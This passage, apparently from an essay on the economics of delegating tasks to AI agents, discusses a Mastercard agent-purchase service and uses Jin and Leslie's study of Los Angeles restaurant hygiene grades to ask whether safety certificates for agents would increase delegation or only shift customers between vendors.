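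Payment companies have begun to build some of the necessary systems. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase, which should make disputes easier to resolve. If people delegate more shopping as a result, it will be hard to tell whether they valued that protection or just found the service convenient.

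The best evidence that certificates change customers' behaviour comes from other markets. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that customers then became more responsive to differences in hygiene. The grades are easy to understand, and public inspectors award them. But diners can respond to grades by switching restaurants without eating out more often. Similarly, a certificate for agents might win customers for the safer vendors without persuading people who now clean up their own disks to delegate the job.
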